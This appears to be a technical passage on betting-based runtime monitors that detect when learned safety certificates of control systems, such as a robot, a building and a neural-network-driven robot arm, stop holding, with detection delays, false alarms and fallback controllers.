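The running example is a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step, it either moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back. On flat ground it slips with probability ¼, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance, with ε = 0.005. A hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely, which violates the condition.

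No step can lower the distance by more than 0.01, so a much smaller b than V(x) is valid. With b = 0.02, a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −¼ and a slip scores ¾. On flat ground these average to zero. Suppose the monitor always stakes 0.4, so that a forward step multiplies its wealth by 0.9 and a slip by 1.3:

| Step | Move | Score | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slip | ¾ | 1.30 |
| 2 | Forward | −¼ | 1.17 |
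| 3 | Slip | ¾ | 1.52 |
| 4 | Slip | ¾ | 1.98 |
| 5 | Forward | −¼ | 1.78 |

On flat ground, about one in ten five-step runs has three or more slips, so a wealth of 1.78 is weak evidence. If the robot slips half the time, as it does at the top of the steepest hill tested, the wealth typically passes 20 after about 38 steps. On the gentlest hill, the highest slip probability is 31%, and detection at that rate takes about 310 steps. The robot still approaches its target on that hill, but more slowly than the certificate requires.

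A constant stake of 0.4 slowly loses money on flat ground, and the robot needs about 600 steps to reach the hill. By then the typical wealth is about 1/3,000, so detection on the steepest hill takes about 140 steps instead of 38. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this with a monitor that stakes nothing unless past scores suggest that the next one will be positive, and that holds back part of its initial money to open new accounts later.

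### Detection delays in experiments

The time to an alarm depends mostly on the size of the violation. If every score averages at least ε′ and none exceeds 1, an account with wealth ρ and a constant stake of ε′/2 leads to an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε′²) · ln(1/(δργ))

observations. Halving the violation therefore quadruples the delay.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of predicting the next score from past ones: weighting all of them equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from nearby states. They changed the dynamics of three simulated control systems and ran each setting 50 times, for at most 32,768 observations. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm at δ = 0.05 and, for settings where at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations.

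| Change | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller, 5% loss of feedback | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% loss of feedback | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |
| Building, 8% loss of heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% loss of heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |

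With the 20% loss of feedback, the average score was 0.038. The formula above gives about 20,000 observations for an even chance of an alarm, so the monitors were roughly ten times faster than their guarantee. With the 5% loss, the certificate was invalid at every step, but every monitor missed this in more than half of the runs.

The building example shows why it helps to compare nearby states. Its certificate does not fall enough at some temperatures but falls more than required at the others, so its average change over the whole run looks acceptable. Averaging also hid violations in the logged data in the previous section.

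The neural tests used 16 controllers and certificates trained by Badings and colleagues. When the monitors tested only that the certificate does not rise on average, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. When they tested for a small required decrease, the best monitor raised an alarm in 78% to 81% of runs.

These percentages are hard to interpret as detection rates. To get longer runs, Giacobbe and colleagues reduced the systems' drift per step to a twentieth of its original size and scaled the noise to match. Nobody verified the certificates for the slowed systems, and the number of runs that contained a violation is unknown, so a run without an alarm may have had nothing to detect. At the original speed, the monitor would also get far fewer observations over the same path.

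### Violations that the monitor misses

A run may be too short for the monitor to raise an alarm even when the certificate is false. In the example loop with its limit at 0.75, the certificate is false if the true standard deviation is 0.11 instead of 0.1. Even an ideal bettor who knew both values could increase the logarithm of its wealth by only 0.0097 per step on average, so it would need about 310 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 20, and the run lasts only 100. If the wealth carried over from run to run, the alarm would typically come in the fourth run, but the 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm would then apply to all runs together instead of to each run.

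The monitor can detect correlated noise because it tests the expected change given the whole observed past. But the stake has to depend on something that reveals the correlation. As with logged data, comparing only nearby states would hide a lasting gust. Such a gust produces several rises in a row, so the monitor also has to consider the direction of the last move or give more weight to the most recent scores.

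A monitor cannot detect rare shocks in advance. In the example loop with its limit at 3, suppose again that the disturbance is zero at most steps and occasionally jumps by 3. Before the first jump, the state stays at 0 and the certificate never rises, so the monitor's wealth cannot grow and there is no evidence against the certificate until the loop fails.

### False alarms over a long life

A betting-based monitor that runs for years will have little money left to bet when a change occurs unless it receives more along the way. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes detectors that open a new account with one unit of money at every step. The paper evaluates them by their average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm, and by their expected detection delay after a real change.

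Adding new money at each step weakens the guarantee. If nothing has changed, total wealth grows by at most 1 per step on average, so it takes at least 1/α steps on average to reach a threshold of 1/α. At ten steps a second, a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only two seconds between false alarms, and guaranteeing an average of a day requires a threshold of 864,000. Wealth grows exponentially after a real change, so it takes only about four and a half times as long to reach 864,000 as to reach 20.

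On real data, the assumption under test may never hold exactly. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that such detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecast streams, at every threshold tested. The automatic response to the alarms, not the alarms themselves, made the forecasts worse.

### A robot arm that stops at the alarm

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* measured how much an alarm helps when the machine acts on it. In the study, a large neural network steered a simulated robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Cao, Wu and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating every command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm locked the arm's joints. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace.

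| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms for a valid certificate | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 |
| Rising from about 4 to 10 | 27% | 19 |

With the rising threshold, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, in runs where an alarm came before the arm would have left the box. In some of the other runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm. There were no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, but this is still compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 10%. The limits in the table do not strictly apply, because the certificates were trained on 20 recorded runs per task and never verified.

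An alarm also does not mean that the system will fail. In another of the study's tests, which added a disturbance to an oscillator, the certificate became invalid and 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe set.

Monitors without a guarantee can warn faster. The rotor-speed signal of van Beers and colleagues uses a window of only 0.6 seconds, but it has no proven limit on false alarms. For an aircraft, the useful measure is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, as used in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025).

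### Fallback after an alarm

An alarm does not restore the certified probability. If the loop switches to a fallback after an alarm, its failure probability is at most the probability that it fails before the alarm plus the probability that the fallback fails afterwards. The betting test bounds neither, because δ limits only the probability of a false alarm.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when using the learned one can no longer be justified. The safety proof depends on the timing of this switch. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the backup must take over while the state is still in a region from which it can recover, and must bring the state back within a deadline. A robot arm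 can lock its joints almost anywhere, but a drone in mid-air has no such option.

The fallback's safety proof must also hold under the conditions that caused the alarm. If the example loop switches to u = −x, a correction too strong for everyday use, the next state is just the disturbance. Its standard deviation stays at 0.1 however long the gusts last, so the limit of 0.75 is 7.5 standard deviations away. This fallback works well against correlated Gaussian gusts, but under the Student-t law with 3 degrees of freedom it still fails within 100 steps with probability 9.4%. A fallback verified against every disturbance up to a physical limit is safer than one whose proof relies on the same noise law as the certificate that has just failed.

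Some systems try to keep the learned controller and repair the guarantee instead. Lutz and colleagues' method can recover part of the certified probability, but only if the engineer knows where the dynamics changed. An alarm does not show that the dynamics are unchanged elsewhere. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves safety in advance for a range of possible values of unknown quantities. The system then tightens its bounds on those quantities during operation, without a new proof.

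Adapting the controller itself is less reliable. It worked in the robot arm study, where correcting the commands with data from three extra runs per fault cut the unsafe runs from 83 to 1 and raised the completed tasks from 12 to 101. But *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) found that a signal that clearly separates changed from normal conditions often did not improve control.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) reverses the bet so that slow detection reduces performance instead of safety. The controller starts with a safety margin large enough for any model error and moves to a smaller one only after enough evidence supports it. In the paper's worked example, the monitor bets against the claim that the error exceeds the smaller margin at least 10% of the time. Each step where the error stays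 within that margin multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each step where it exceeds the margin multiplies the wealth by 0.55. Sixty-two steps in a row within the margin are enough to bring the wealth above 20, and a single step outside it cancels the gain from about twelve of them.

The test does not require i.i.d. disturbances. It shows only that the risk was low enough at some point in the past, so Trakas and colleagues add an allowance for how much the risk may have grown since. The engineer still has to justify that allowance and the starting margin by other means.
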